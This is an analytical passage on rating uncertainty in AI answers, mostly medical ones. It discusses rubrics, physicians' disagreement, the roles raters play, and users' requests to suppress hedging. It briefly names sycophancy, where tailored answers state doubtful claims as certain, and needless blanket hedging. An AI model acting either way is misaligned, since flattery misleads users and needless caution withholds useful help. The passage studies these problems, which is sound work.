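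*ClinAlign* (2026), a project on training health models from clinicians' preferences, uses similar categories but ties them to what the model should do. It treats uncertainty as reducible if a follow-up question could resolve it, and as irreducible if the patient needs an examination, a test or a visit to a professional. If the model's 15% doubt comes from not knowing the user's doses, it should ask for them, but if the answer depends on how well the user's kidneys work, it should recommend a test.

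Neither set of categories clearly covers a third possibility, that the interaction is well documented but the model's answers about it are unreliable. A physician could reasonably label that question "no uncertainty" and mark down the hedged yes, even though the model has a 15% chance of being wrong. Physicians can judge whether a question calls for doubt, but the developer has to measure how reliable the model's answers are.

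Asking for more information doesn't always work either. In an example from *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), a user demands a definitive cause for a headache and refuses to give more details. The assistant declines to diagnose it, lists possible causes from dehydration to infection, and recommends seeing a professional.

Criteria can be specific to a single question. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which describes a method for training models on rubrics, gives the example of a user who wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. A reply loses 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants. It gains 7 for discussing clinical trial evidence while preserving uncertainty about the effects. A rater can check for these statements without deciding whether the whole reply sounds humble enough. The trained model avoided the false claim that the original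 model had made, although this is a single case chosen to illustrate the method.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) offers a more general scale for medical answers. The table applies it to invented replies about the two medicines, assuming that the risk depends on the dose.

| Score | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expresses false certainty | "Yes, that's completely safe." |
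| 2 | Hedges generically | "Always consult a doctor before combining medicines." |
| 3 | Names the source of the doubt | "I can't rule out an interaction without knowing your doses." |
| 4 | Matches confidence to the evidence and separates what is known from what isn't | "They're usually safe together at standard doses, but I don't know yours." |
| 5 | Also explains why the doubt matters and gives a next step | "They're usually safe together at standard doses, but high doses can interact. Check yours with a pharmacist before taking both." |

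This rubric places the blanket disclaimer near the bottom of its scale, unlike rules that reward any caveat. In emergencies, it gives its top score only to clear advice without hedging that could affect care. OpenAI's compliant reply about the gas leak would score poorly by that standard. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether raters apply the rubric consistently.

Physicians don't always agree on how to apply HealthBench's criteria. They gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of cases overall and in 19.2% of cases about hedging, the lowest rate among the seven groups of criteria. They disagreed more when information was missing:

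| Kind of uncertainty in the question | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed more when questions were incomplete, but not when the medical evidence was unsettled. A guideline can address this by telling raters which response to prefer when the user leaves out a detail such as a dose. This might reduce disagreement only slightly, since the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most cases also had just two graders.

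Physicians' criteria can also be wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, compared the 985 clinical criteria in a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of them (89%) and contradicted 28. An AI system made these comparisons, and the researchers allow for an error rate of up to 3%. Even a few wrong criteria matter in training, because a model earns points for bad advice each time it follows one.

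### Preference, fact or rule

Developers also have to decide what a rater's choice represents. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters. Under the extension model, raters judge as the developer would. Under the evidence model, they help establish a fact, either about the world or about what a community believes. Under the authority model, they represent the public and have some right to decide how the system should behave.

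| Role | Possible question about the medicines | Suitable raters | How to check their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which reply best fits our guideline?" | People who apply it as the developer would | Compare with the developer's own labels |
| Evidence about a fact | "Given what you know, can a patient combine these two?" | Pharmacists | See whether they agree with each other |
| Authority | "How sure should a chatbot be before it answers?" | A random, representative group | Don't require agreement |

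Many guidelines don't make the rater's role clear. Coyne's example is the instruction to InstructGPT's raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take it as a request for company policy, personal judgment or community standards. If raters interpret it differently, the preference data mix answers to several questions, which may help explain why raters agree so little.

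"Which reply about the two medicines is better?" also mixes several questions. A pharmacist should estimate whether the medicines are safe together, which is a question of fact. How sure the model was is also a question of fact, but the developer has to measure it over many answers. How much doubt to mention is a matter of policy, so a rater should apply a written rule. A rater's own preference is a good guide to which reply is clearer or more pleasant, provided that both convey the same degree of doubt.

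Coyne likewise recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions, each with suitable raters and instructions. He classifies a judgment about a medicine's dose as evidence about a fact, and leaves tone mostly to the developer. He acknowledges that separate processes cost more and that someone still has to decide how much each dimension counts.

Adding raters helps establish a fact only if they tend to be right. If three raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If a confident tone misleads them so often that each is right only 40% of the time, that figure falls to 35%. A developer that relies on voting should therefore check raters' accuracy on confidently worded errors.

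It is harder to say who should decide how much risk of error is acceptable. If the developer decides, it is clearly responsible for the harm that follows, which Coyne counts in favor of the extension model. But a small group of employees would be setting the level of risk for every user. A representative public group would have a better claim to make that choice, but the developer might use the group's decision to avoid blame.

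### What users ask for

Users could also set the norm themselves. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 128 sets of custom instructions (standing requests to a chatbot) shared on Reddit. The most common approach was to suppress some default behavior, often hedging or refusals. One user wrote, "Skip disclaimers about your expertise level."

Clark and colleagues represent a user's tolerance for error as a number between 0 and 1. A user at 0 would rather miss information than receive a false claim, while a user at 1 wants as much information as possible and accepts more errors. They propose that chatbots offer settings for this tolerance and for how models express uncertainty. A model asked about the two medicines could then abstain for a user at 0 and give a hedged yes to a user at 1.

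People who write custom instructions and post them online are probably less satisfied with the defaults than most users are, so their requests don't show what most people want. Users may also ask for something that would mislead them or others. In one request that Zhang and colleagues generated, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats, and wants it to sound "like a guaranteed win". Clark and colleagues recognize that tailoring answers to users' preferences can lead to sycophancy. A setting could safely control how long a caveat is, or whether the model answers when it is 85% confident, but it shouldn't let the model present that answer as certain.

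### One default or several

A single norm for all topics is easier for raters to remember and for researchers to test. It also lets users learn what a model's words mean. If "probably" meant 60% in an answer about films and 90% in one about medicines, users would have to know which scale applied.

The case for varying the norm is that the same reply can serve one person well and another badly. A patient who asks about a drug combination may need to hear that a pharmacist can check it, while a pharmacist who asks the same question needs the model to name the interaction. In a hospital system connected to a drug database, the model should look up the answer instead of hedging. Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest giving more weight to communication and safety in tasks for patients, and to reasoning about the order of events in summaries of long medical records.

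Flexible norms are easier to abuse, because a developer could choose the scoring weights that make its model look best. Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the weights before seeing the results, justify them and report the unweighted scores too. Varying the wording with the stakes is also risky. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers already interpret probability words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. If a model also used weaker words for serious matters, readers could discount the same answer twice.

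ODNI's directive combines the two approaches. Every agency uses the same terms for the same probabilities, but each may add standards suited to its own work. A chatbot's developer could similarly fix the meaning of "probably" but let the situation determine how confident the chatbot must be to answer, how much it explains and what next step it recommends.

### Designing the rating task

Whatever form the norm takes, raters need a way to check whether an answer is right. The simplest remedy for a bias toward confident errors is to show raters the correct answer. In the small test described earlier, people who had a reference answer graded hedged and plain replies with about equal accuracy. Jiang and colleagues want clinicians to write the reference answers and list acceptable alternatives before anyone sees the model's replies, so that a persuasive reply can't influence the standard.

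However, a rater who knows the correct answer may mark down a hedge that the model had good reason to use. To avoid hindsight in grading requests for information, Jiang and colleagues have raters judge them by what the model could have known at the time. For hedges, a developer could show raters how often the model is right on similar questions. A rater who knew the model was right 85% of the time could judge whether "probably" was fair.

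Scoring correctness separately from tone is a further safeguard. Jiang and colleagues use separate scales for accuracy, uncertainty and communication, and Coyne cites research in which separate ratings worked better than one overall rating. But separate scales may not be enough, since the crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues let their general impression of an answer affect their judgment of its facts. A developer could have different people judge correctness and tone, and remove hedges and strengtheners before the fact-check. A pharmacist would then judge only the claim that a patient can combine the two medicines. The developer could use a scoring rule to combine that verdict with the original wording, without asking anyone which reply they liked better.

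Developers can also train raters against the bias. Practice sets could include confident replies that turn out to be wrong and hedged replies whose doubt was justified, with feedback after each choice. Players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game learned from such feedback, but raters would need to learn the harder skill of crediting a justified hedge even when the answer turns out to be right. The sets should also include needless hedges, so that raters don't learn to reward all humility, as InstructGPT's raters may have done. Developers would still have to test whether the training changes raters' choices on new questions.

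Raters also need a way to report that they can't judge a reply. Jiang and colleagues have them record "Indeterminate" with a reason, and keep these cases separate from poor scores and from criteria that don't apply. If many raters gave the missing dose as their reason, the developer would know to add the dose to the question or write a rule for questions that omit it. Before raters discuss a difficult case, they could each write down their own judgment, as the IPCC advises its authors to do, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.
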